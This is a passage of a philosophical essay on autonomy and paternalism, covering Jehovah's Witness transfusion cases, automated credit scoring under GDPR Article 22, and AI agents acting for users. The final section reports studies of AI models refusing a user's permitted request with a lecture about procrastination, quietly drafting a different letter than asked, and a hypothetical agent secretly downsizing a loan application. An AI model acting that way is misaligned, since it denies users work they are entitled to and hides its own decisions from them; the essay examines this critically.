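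A right to decide for oneself also protects people who would rather not decide. Some patients hate making medical decisions and would pay to avoid them. They may ask the doctor to choose, but he can't take over just because he has noticed their reluctance. Scanlon's and Darwall's arguments are about what people have reason to want and what they can demand of each other, so an experiment on what people do want can make these arguments more plausible but can't replace them.

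### Emergencies and hypothetical consent

If Mrs. Malette had carried no card, Shulman could lawfully have given her a transfusion. The Ontario court's preferred explanation was that necessity excuses the doctor from needing consent. This is more accurate than saying, as lawyers sometimes do, that an unconscious patient has given implied consent to emergency treatment, because someone who arrives unconscious has not agreed to anything.

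Hypothetical consent is what a patient would have agreed to if asked. Ronald Dworkin objected in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", and the same is true of hypothetical permission, including presumed consent to organ donation. But what a patient would have wanted can still matter. David Enoch suggested in 2017 that people care about autonomy because they want the final say over their own lives and because they want their lives to fit their deepest values. Hypothetical consent can't give a patient the final say, but it can help a doctor avoid treating her in a way that is alien to her values. This is a reason to ask what this patient would want before asking what most people want.

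Hypothetical consent can guide a doctor who has no better evidence of what a patient wants, but it can't overrule an actual refusal. Shulman wondered whether Mrs. Malette would have changed her mind if he could have warned her. She might have, but a doctor could say this about any refusal he dislikes. If such guesses could override a refusal, the right to refuse would protect only patients whose doctors agreed with them.

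### When a refusal may not be real

Mill himself allowed a stranger to seize a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, if there is no time to warn him. The man wants to cross the river, not fall into it, so the stranger is helping him do what he wants. Joel Feinberg developed this idea into what he called soft paternalism, which permits interference with someone's dangerous choice only when the choice is substantially involuntary, for example because of ignorance, pressure or confusion, or when a temporary delay is needed to find out whether it is. Feinberg rejected hard paternalism, which would stop even a fully informed and voluntary choice, and doubted that the soft kind was really paternalism.

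Shulman's doubts about the card were soft paternalist doubts. But he couldn't settle them by waiting, because Mrs. Malette might have died before she could answer. The transfusion also wasn't temporary, unlike holding a man back from a bridge, because Shulman couldn't take the blood out again once she woke up and confirmed her refusal.

The strongest argument for Shulman is that a patient who gets a transfusion she didn't want can complain and perhaps recover from it, but one who dies because of an outdated card can do neither. On this argument, doctors who are unsure should risk the mistake that leaves the patient alive. But this assumes that death is the worst outcome, which Mrs. Malette denied. She believed a transfusion would put her eternal life at risk, and that losing it would be worse than dying. The argument is much more persuasive when a doctor is unsure what the patient believes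 than when he simply doesn't share the belief.

Denmark nevertheless based its law on a similar argument. Leif Lindholm, a 67-year-old Jehovah's Witness, fell through a roof in 2014. He had refused blood in 2010 while conscious and seriously ill, and he was carrying a signed refusal from 2012. After the fall he was disoriented and then lost consciousness. His family insisted that he would refuse blood. His doctors tried other treatments for two days, including medicine that helps the body make blood, then gave him one bag of blood when they thought he would otherwise die. He died a month later from causes unrelated to the transfusion.

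Under Danish law, a refusal of blood binds doctors only if the patient makes it during the current illness, after a health professional has explained the consequences. The Supreme Court of Denmark's *Blood transfusion to member of Jehovah's Witnesses was legal* (2022) explains that Lindholm's card could not meet this condition. In *Lindholm and the Estate after Leif Lindholm v. Denmark* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously accepted the Danish rule, holding that states may decide whether to make advance refusals binding.

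Mrs. Malette would have lost under this rule. The Danish government's main defence was that hospitals can't reliably tell whether an old document expresses what a patient wants now, and that an unconscious patient might have preferred to live. That is a sensible worry about documents in general, and the rule did protect patients whose wishes were uncertain. But it also overrode Lindholm's wishes, which were clear. The chief physician testified that he had never doubted the family's account of them.

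In March 2026 the leaders of Jehovah's Witnesses allowed members to store their own blood for later use. In September, as Boston 25 News' *Jehovah's Witnesses allow blood-derived products but keep ban on whole-blood transfusions* reports, they let members decide for themselves whether to accept red cells, white cells, platelets and plasma from donors. They still forbid whole blood. A doctor who now finds a 2020 card refusing all blood products has a reason for doubt that Shulman didn't have, since the patient may have refused red cells only because her religion required it. But she may also have prayed about the new policy and decided to keep refusing. The change in doctrine is a reason to ask her relatives what she thinks, if there is time, but it doesn't entitle the doctor to assume she has changed her mind.

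A doctor might also doubt a refusal because the patient may have been pressured into it. The Los Angeles Times' *Jehovah's Witnesses ease policy on transfusions* (2026) quotes Mitch Melin, a former member, who warns that Witnesses who defy the blood policy could be shunned. Some people might find the threat of losing their family and friends too serious to resist. Yet most believers belong to communities that expect things of them, and if that were enough to make a choice involuntary, few religious choices would be voluntary. A doctor can address some of the doubt by speaking to a conscious patient alone. If the patient is unconscious, he needs evidence of pressure on her in particular, and Shulman had none.

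Long-term incapacity is harder still. Suppose a Witness signs a refusal of blood at 60 and has severe dementia at 75. She no longer remembers her religion, but she enjoys her garden, and she now needs a transfusion. Ronald Dworkin argued that her earlier decision should govern, because it expresses the values that shaped her whole life. Rebecca Dresser replied that doctors should give more weight to the patient's current interests, because she can still enjoy being alive. Mrs. Malette's case doesn't resolve this disagreement, because she woke up with the same convictions she had before the accident.

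### Asking someone else to decide

Deciding for someone doesn't wrong her if she has asked you to do it. A traveller can ask a friend to choose the hotel, and a patient can appoint her sister to make medical decisions if she falls ill. The patient then loses control over each decision, but she has used her authority to arrange this. The sister has to stay within what the patient asked for, and the patient can normally take the power back while still competent. Mill thought some delegation is too extreme to be valid. He denied that anyone can freely sell himself into slavery, since he would be using his freedom to give up all of it.

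Delegating a decision can also go wrong when someone else takes it over without the person's knowledge. In *Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a Jehovah's Witness who had registered a refusal of blood and recorded it again in a lasting power of attorney. The following year, while bleeding internally, she signed another refusal at her local hospital, which sent her to one in Madrid known for treatment without blood. Before she arrived, doctors there faxed a judge, wrongly stating that she had refused all treatment and had done so only verbally. The judge didn't know who she was but authorised whatever treatment would save her. Nobody told her about the authorisation, and surgeons gave her blood.

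The court didn't doubt that the doctors had saved her life, but it unanimously found a violation of her rights and awarded her 12,000 euros. It observed that the judge had in effect transferred the power to decide from her to the doctors. She had accepted the transfer to Madrid because she trusted the hospital there to treat her without blood, and the hospital used the transfer to seek the judge's permission instead of hers.

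The two European cases were decided differently mainly because Spain had promised to obey advance refusals and Denmark had not. They therefore show what European states may legally do, but not whether Lindholm's doctors wronged him morally. On Darwall's view the doctors probably did, because a person's authority over his body doesn't come from legislation.

### Decisions that bind people who disagree

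Governments often make decisions for people who have not consented. The Ontario court accepted that a state may require medical procedures to remove a health threat to the community, and Mill's principle also allows this because the procedures protect other people. In the essay where he attacked paternal government, Kant also held that a law can be just if a whole people could agree to it, even if many would vote against it today. He used this test for laws that secure everyone's freedom, such as a fair tax, and didn't think it allowed a ruler to decide how his subjects should be happy.

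A harder example is a town that adds fluoride to its water to protect people's teeth, largely for the residents' own good, even though some of them object. All the residents share one water supply, so the town has to choose one policy for everybody. If residents vote on it, each objector has as much say as anyone else, which Waldron regards as a way of respecting people who disagree. An objector can still complain that the majority chose badly, or that the town should help him buy a filter, but it is harder for him to say that someone has taken over a decision that was his alone.

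That defence doesn't extend to Mrs. Malette. Nobody else needed a common policy on whether she received blood, so a vote by her neighbours could not have given them the right to transfuse her. The defence covers only part of Denmark's rule. Hospitals do need a common rule about which documents count as proof of a refusal, and a parliament is the right body to make one. But Denmark's rule also determines what happens to a particular person's body when everyone knows what he wants.

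### The overridden patient and the manipulated one

Suppose Mrs. Malette had stayed conscious. Shulman explains the danger, and she refuses. He then lies to her, saying that her daughter has telephoned, sobbing, and begged her to accept the blood. Her daughter actually supports the refusal. Mrs. Malette has just lost her husband and can't bear to hurt her child, so she agrees, and she survives.

This time she has given consent of a sort, but as with the guilt trip, it depends on something she could not knowingly have agreed to. She could also have refused in spite of her daughter, whereas in the real case Shulman gave her no chance to resist. If the wrong depended only on how much control someone loses at the time, transfusing her while she was unconscious would clearly be worse.

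But the real Mrs. Malette could say that she had refused and that a doctor had ignored her. She had not broken her own rule. The manipulated Mrs. Malette believes that she gave up her faith when it was tested, and may be ashamed for years. She might quarrel with her daughter over a telephone call that never happened. If she never finds out that Shulman engineered her decision, she will blame herself for it and won't know that she has a complaint against him.

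This difference depends on what the patients learn. If everyone had kept the transfusion secret from the real Mrs. Malette, she would have gone home believing the doctors had obeyed her card, and she would have suffered no distress. Shulman would still have given her blood without permission, and the secrecy would have been a second wrong. The manipulated patient might discover the lie when her daughter next visits. She would know that Shulman had interfered with her decision, but she might never be sure what she would have decided if he had been honest.

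## Credit scores and the claim that automated decisions violate dignity

Unlike Mrs. Malette, who knew who had overruled her and could sue him, a German woman whom the courts call OQ had trouble finding out who was responsible for refusing her a loan. The lender turned her down after SCHUFA, a private credit agency, passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and explained in broad terms how it calculates scores, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, saying they were trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

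Critics often say that automated decisions like this offend human dignity. An automated decision is one that a computer system produces about a person without meaningful human judgment. OQ's complaints were more specific, and the courts said little about dignity in dealing with them.

### How a score became a decision

SCHUFA's score predicts how likely a person is to do something, such as repay a loan. The company assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes that she will behave as they did. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who took no action against SCHUFA, so OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

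Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. It has three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the company.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights.
- The person has explicitly consented.

A company that relies on a contract or on consent to justify an automated decision must at least let the person affected give her side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

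In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that SCHUFA's credit score was itself a decision. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automatic. The score also affected people seriously, because banks refused a loan in almost all cases when it was too low. The court was also worried about a loophole. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

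According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the court's first chance to interpret Article 22. The court read the article as a prohibition, so this kind of scoring is illegal unless an exception applies, even if nobody objects. But the ruling covers only scores on which a lender "draws strongly". If a bank gives the score only modest weight alongside payslips and an interview, the score probably doesn't count as a decision by the agency.

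### What a company has to explain

In a second case, over a much smaller sum, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer known as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't afford it. The agency later told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that made her look very creditworthy. This information could hardly explain why she had failed the assessment.

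An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought that CK should get her own data, the mathematical formula and the value the agency had given her for each factor. He also wanted her to see a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check whether the agency was telling the truth. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation", and that the agency had to tell her, briefly and clearly, which of her data it had used and how. A complex formula would not be enough, and neither would a description of every step, because she couldn't be expected to understand either. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

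An agency can't refuse to explain just because its system is complicated. If it says an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. So SCHUFA could no longer turn down OQ's request just by citing trade secrecy.

Article 22 had not changed by late October 2026, but the EU was negotiating over it. The European Commission had proposed new wording in 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would stop treating the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments seem to have had similar doubts. A compromise text described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) keeps the prohibition but makes the contract exception easier to use, by allowing an automated decision to count as "necessary"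 for a contract even if a person could have made it. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the governments agreed their position on the whole package on 21 October, and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February.

### Where the dignity argument comes from

Rules like Article 22 are older than most of the technology they now cover. France's data protection law of 1978 barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. Public bodies and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for such a judgment. The law also entitled people to learn and dispute the reasoning behind automated processing when its results were used against them.

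An EU directive of 1995 extended a version of the rule to public bodies and companies in all member states, with creditworthiness as one of its examples. The Commission had given two reasons for it. In 1990 it said that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and that they lose the chance to do so if an institution looks only at their "data shadow". In 1992 it worried that a computer's answer looks so objective that an official may give it too much weight and abdicate his own responsibility. This second reason is about the official's conduct, so it would apply even if the applicant had no wish to take part.

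Neither reason refers to dignity, but both can be connected to it through German constitutional law. The German constitution makes human dignity inviolable. In the 1950s the lawyer Günter Dürig interpreted this to mean that the state violates a person's dignity when it reduces him to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity. This interpretation, now called the object formula, clearly draws on Kant. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court used it to strike down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked passenger plane, because the state would have been treating the passengers as objects in an operation to save other people.

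The same court had applied the idea to data in a 1969 case about someone who refused to answer an official survey about holidays. The judges said that the state may not treat a person as a thing by cataloguing her whole personality, but they thought that asking about holidays fell far short of this. In a 1983 case about the national census, the court recognised a right to decide in principle who may use one's personal data.

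The object formula has a weakness, which the court admitted in a 1970 case about phone tapping. People are often mere objects of the law, because they have to obey it whatever their interests. A tax office, for example, applies a formula to people's incomes without asking what they think of it. The judges therefore looked for something worse, such as treatment that shows contempt for a person's worth. It is hard to find contempt in a phone company's doubts about a 10-euro contract. The object formula also concerns what states do, and reaches private companies such as SCHUFA only indirectly. In OQ's case, the CJEU explained Article 22 by the risks of automated processing, including mistakes and discrimination. Someone could worry about these risks without having any theory of dignity.

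### Four complaints

Suppose Lena applies online for a car loan, and the bank refuses within seconds because her credit score is 50 and the minimum is 60. The scoring company took off 15 points because she moved house last year, and 25 for an unpaid phone bill that belongs to another woman with the same name. If Lena says the bank has violated her dignity, she could mean at least four things.

If Lena's objection is that she never consented to a machine judging her, it would apply equally to a loan officer who turned her down. Mrs. Malette's permission mattered because the blood was going into her body, whereas the bank is deciding what to do with its own money. Lena has a better claim to control her personal data, but she would have that claim whether a person or a machine used it. An explanation, appeal or human review after the score can't supply consent that was missing when the company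 calculated it. An explanation beforehand could at most make her consent better informed.

She could also mean that nobody gave her reasons. The obvious remedy is an explanation that is true and that she can use. An appeal that ends in another unexplained refusal doesn't help, nor does a human reviewer who just confirms the result.

The kind of explanation that the CJEU suggested can mislead, though. Lena would have scored 65 if she hadn't moved and 75 without the phone bill, so either change would have got her the loan. If the company tells her only about the move, it has picked which true fact to mention, like the seller of the fat-free cereal. She can't undo the move, and she won't discover the mistake about the bill. The court also pointed out a separate right that Lena can use to protect herself, which is to see the data and check that they are correct. Even with a complete explanation,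 she might learn only which facts made the difference, and not why moving house should count against anyone.

Third, she may mean that nobody heard her side. An appeal resolves this complaint if what she says can change the result. An explanation doesn't, though she may need one to know what to say. A human review resolves it only if the reviewer listens to her rather than just rereading the same screen. If dignity is a rank, as Waldron thinks, this complaint is the one most clearly about dignity, because a hearing was one of the privileges of rank.

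It is less clear that the listener has to be human. If Lena could upload proof that the bill isn't hers and the system then raised her score to 75, it would have taken account of everything she had to say about the bill. But the system can take account only of facts its designers thought to ask for. If the bill had been hers and she had missed it because she was in hospital, a person could understand why that matters even if the form had no box for it.

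Finally, she could mean that the company judged her by statistics about other people. Suppose 10 in every 100 people with her score fail to repay. If the bank refuses all 100, it turns away 90 who would have repaid. Each of the 90 can truthfully say she would repay, but the other 10 would say so too, so the bank can't tell them apart by asking.

Even with an explanation, a human reviewer or an appeal, Lena would still be judged by how other people behave. An explanation would make this more obvious, and a human reviewer would generalise too. Frederick Schauer pointed out in a 2003 book that all judgments from evidence depend on generalisations. A loan officer who trusts Lena because she has always paid her rent is relying on how such people usually behave. An appeal helps somewhat more, because it lets her add facts that put her in a smaller and more relevant group.

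The complaint makes more sense as a demand about which facts a lender uses. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argued in 2011 that treating people as individuals means using all the relevant information about them that is reasonably available. Benjamin Eidelson added that one should pay attention to how a person has run her own life, and not treat her choices as already determined by her group. On both views, a lender does something wrong if it ignores Lena's ten years of paid bills and looks at her postcode, but not if it looks mainly at her bills, even though it uses statistics in both cases. German law goes a small way toward this by forbidding lenders to use credit scores calculated only from addresses.

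### What people think of these decisions

Ordinary people also seem to mix several complaints together. In 2018 Reuben Binns and colleagues published *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"*, a study of how people judge the justice of algorithmic decisions. They described imaginary cases, such as a refused loan or a higher insurance premium, and gave people explanations in four styles. The explanations listed how much each fact had counted, stated what would have had to be different for the decision to change, described the most similar past case, or gave statistics about people in the same categories.

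Participants complained that the decisions were arbitrary and undignified and that they generalised about people. The style of explanation made a clear difference mainly when the same person could compare several styles, but someone who gets a refusal letter usually sees only one. Some participants also thought automation made a decision fairer, because a computer had no grudge against anybody. This early evidence came from hypothetical cases, and it does not support the idea that a better-written explanation will satisfy most people.

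Later experiments compared human decisions with automated ones. In 2022 Paul Formosa and colleagues asked people to imagine medical decisions made by a human or an AI system. People found the AI dehumanising. But when the decision was about who would get scarce treatment, how respected people felt depended more on whether they got what they wanted than on who decided. A credit decision is more like allocating scarce treatment than making a diagnosis, so some of the indignity people report may be disappointment at the outcome.

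In the same year, Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia reported two experiments on imaginary court cases. People thought human judges were fairer than AI judges, but the gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision that people could understand. This suggests that a good part of the objection to machines is about reasons and being heard. The results don't show that the rest of the objection is irrational, or that people would feel the same about their own cases.

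### Against a right to a human decision

The legal scholar Aziz Huq argued in 2020 that there is no good general case for a right to a human decision. He considered the arguments that humans are more accurate, that people have an interest in taking part and getting reasons, that machines fail to treat people as individuals, and that machine decisions can harm people other than the applicant. He thought each argument either applied to human officials as well or didn't apply to all machines. He instead proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which he thought would usually deal better with worries about due process, privacy and discrimination.

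Much of this is convincing. A loan officer's mind is at least as hard to inspect as SCHUFA's formula, and he may sincerely give a reason that had nothing to do with his decision. He may also be prejudiced. During the pandemic, the American government guaranteed emergency loans to small businesses, and private lenders chose whom to serve. Sabrina Howell and colleagues found in 2024 that when traditional banks automated how they processed these loans, they lent more to Black-owned firms. This is good evidence that removing people from a decision can remove some of their bias, but it isn't evidence that credit scores are fair, because the lenders carried no credit risk.

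Adding a person to an automated system may not help either. Ben Green examined 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't do the checking involved. He also thought the policies make it easier to defend bad systems. In Kentucky, where judges receive bail recommendations based on a risk score, Alex Albright found that they overruled lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. A reviewer who has a minute per case, and who must justify disagreeing with the computer but not agreeing with it, will probably agree, as the Commission feared in 1992.

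Courts have started to notice when human review is only symbolic. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam considered Uber drivers who had lost their accounts after the company's software suspected them of fraud. Uber said that its staff had checked the cases, but the court thought their part was little more than symbolic. Similarly, under the CJEU's reasoning in OQ's case, if a bank employee refuses almost everyone with a low score, signing the refusal letter doesn't make the decision a human one.

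One reply to Huq draws on Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson's 2019 argument that in a democracy people should be judged by others who could be judged in turn. A judge who sends someone to prison knows that she could be prosecuted too, while a machine faces no comparable risk. This is a serious argument about criminal trials, but it is much weaker for phone contracts, because few customers care whether the person checking their credit has ever worried about their own credit.

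Another reply is that a shared score can do harm on a larger scale than one loan officer can. If a prejudiced loan officer turns Lena down, she can try the bank across the road, but if every bank uses the same score, the other woman's phone bill will count against her at all of them. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that an arbitrary decision isn't usually a moral problem by itself, but becomes one when the same system, or several built on the same data, shuts someone out of a wide range of opportunities. This is a good reason to treat scoring companies more strictly than individual lenders. It isn't a reason to prefer human decisions as such, though, since different banks could use different algorithms.

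Lena's case suggests a more limited right, to appeal to a human after a machine has decided. If a score is well calibrated, about 10 percent of the people it gives a 10 percent risk of default do default. SCHUFA's score could meet this standard perfectly and still be wrong about Lena, because one mistaken phone bill hardly affects an average over millions of people. She needs a way to get the mistake corrected, and sometimes she needs somebody who can understand a fact the system cannot record. That person must have the time and the power to change the result. Huq could accept most of this, since he was arguing against a general right to have humans decide. Appeals would also cost less than having humans make every decision, because most people who get their loan will not appeal.

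### Consent when refusing costs the loan

Article 22 lets a bank use a fully automated decision if the applicant explicitly consents. Suppose the bank tells Lena on its website that it will assess her automatically, and she can't apply unless she ticks a box to agree. It isn't clear that ticking the box gives the bank meaningful permission, because the GDPR requires consent to be freely given. Under its introductory text, consent isn't free if the person can't refuse without being disadvantaged.

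Consent isn't invalid just because refusing would have serious consequences. A patient who will die without an operation can still consent to it. The bank's case differs because the bank itself decided that people who won't tick the box can't borrow, whereas the surgeon didn't make death the consequence of refusing. But banks may attach some conditions to loans, and nobody thinks that a bank coerces Lena by requiring proof of income.

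So it matters whether the condition is fair and what else she could do. If another bank would have a person look at her application, or this one would do so if she waited a week, then ticking the box is a real choice. If every lender requires the same box and uses the same score, her tick shows only that she wants a car. It would be more honest for the bank to rely on one of the other exceptions and admit that it isn't asking for her consent. The compromise text on Article 22 would encourage this, since a bank could more easily call its automated decision necessary for the contract. Lena would no longer have to tick a meaningless box, but she would also lose the argument that the bank never got her permission. She would still have the right to ask for a person to intervene and to contest the result.

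Even freely given consent covers less than companies may hope. If Lena agrees to an automated assessment, her consent addresses only the first of the four complaints. She can still complain that the assessment used another woman's bill, just as a student who agrees to sit an exam can still complain if the examiner gives her someone else's mark.

### Delegating choices to an AI agent

Some people now willingly let machines make decisions for them. Suppose Lena asks an AI agent, a program that can carry out tasks on her behalf, to find her the cheapest car loan and apply for it. The agent visits six lenders and ticks a box at each one agreeing to automated assessment. Lena has authorised the applications, but if she has never heard of credit scoring, it is hard to argue that she has explicitly consented to it. An agent that asked her about every box would be of little use, so it would be better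 for her to tell it in advance which permissions it may give, and for the agent to ask her about any she hasn't thought about.

An AI agent may also depart from what its user asked for. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) collects public complaints about assistants that used what they knew about a person to resist or change that person's instructions. In one, a user asked for another image prompt and called it a final attempt. The assistant listed the earlier "final" attempts, told the user that this was procrastination and refused to help. This was paternalistic in Shiffrin's sense. People who post complaints online aren't a representative sample, so we can't tell from these reports how common such behaviour is.

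In an experiment with 360 people, Yang compared an assistant that openly resisted an instruction with one that quietly did something else. When the assistant openly resisted, fewer people finished the task, but the letters they sent did what they had asked for. When it quietly wrote a letter suspending an arrangement instead of cancelling it, 75 percent of people sent the letter. Many may have decided suspending was a better idea, but 11 people sent it even though they still said they wanted to cancel.

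If the assistant had argued with these 11 people, they could have answered its arguments, as people could with the persuasive chatbots. Instead it gave them a finished letter, which they could have read and changed. Lena could also check her agent's six applications, but she hired it so that she wouldn't have to. If it decides from her past spending that she can't afford a car, and applies for a smaller loan without telling her, she may never learn that it made a decision about her.
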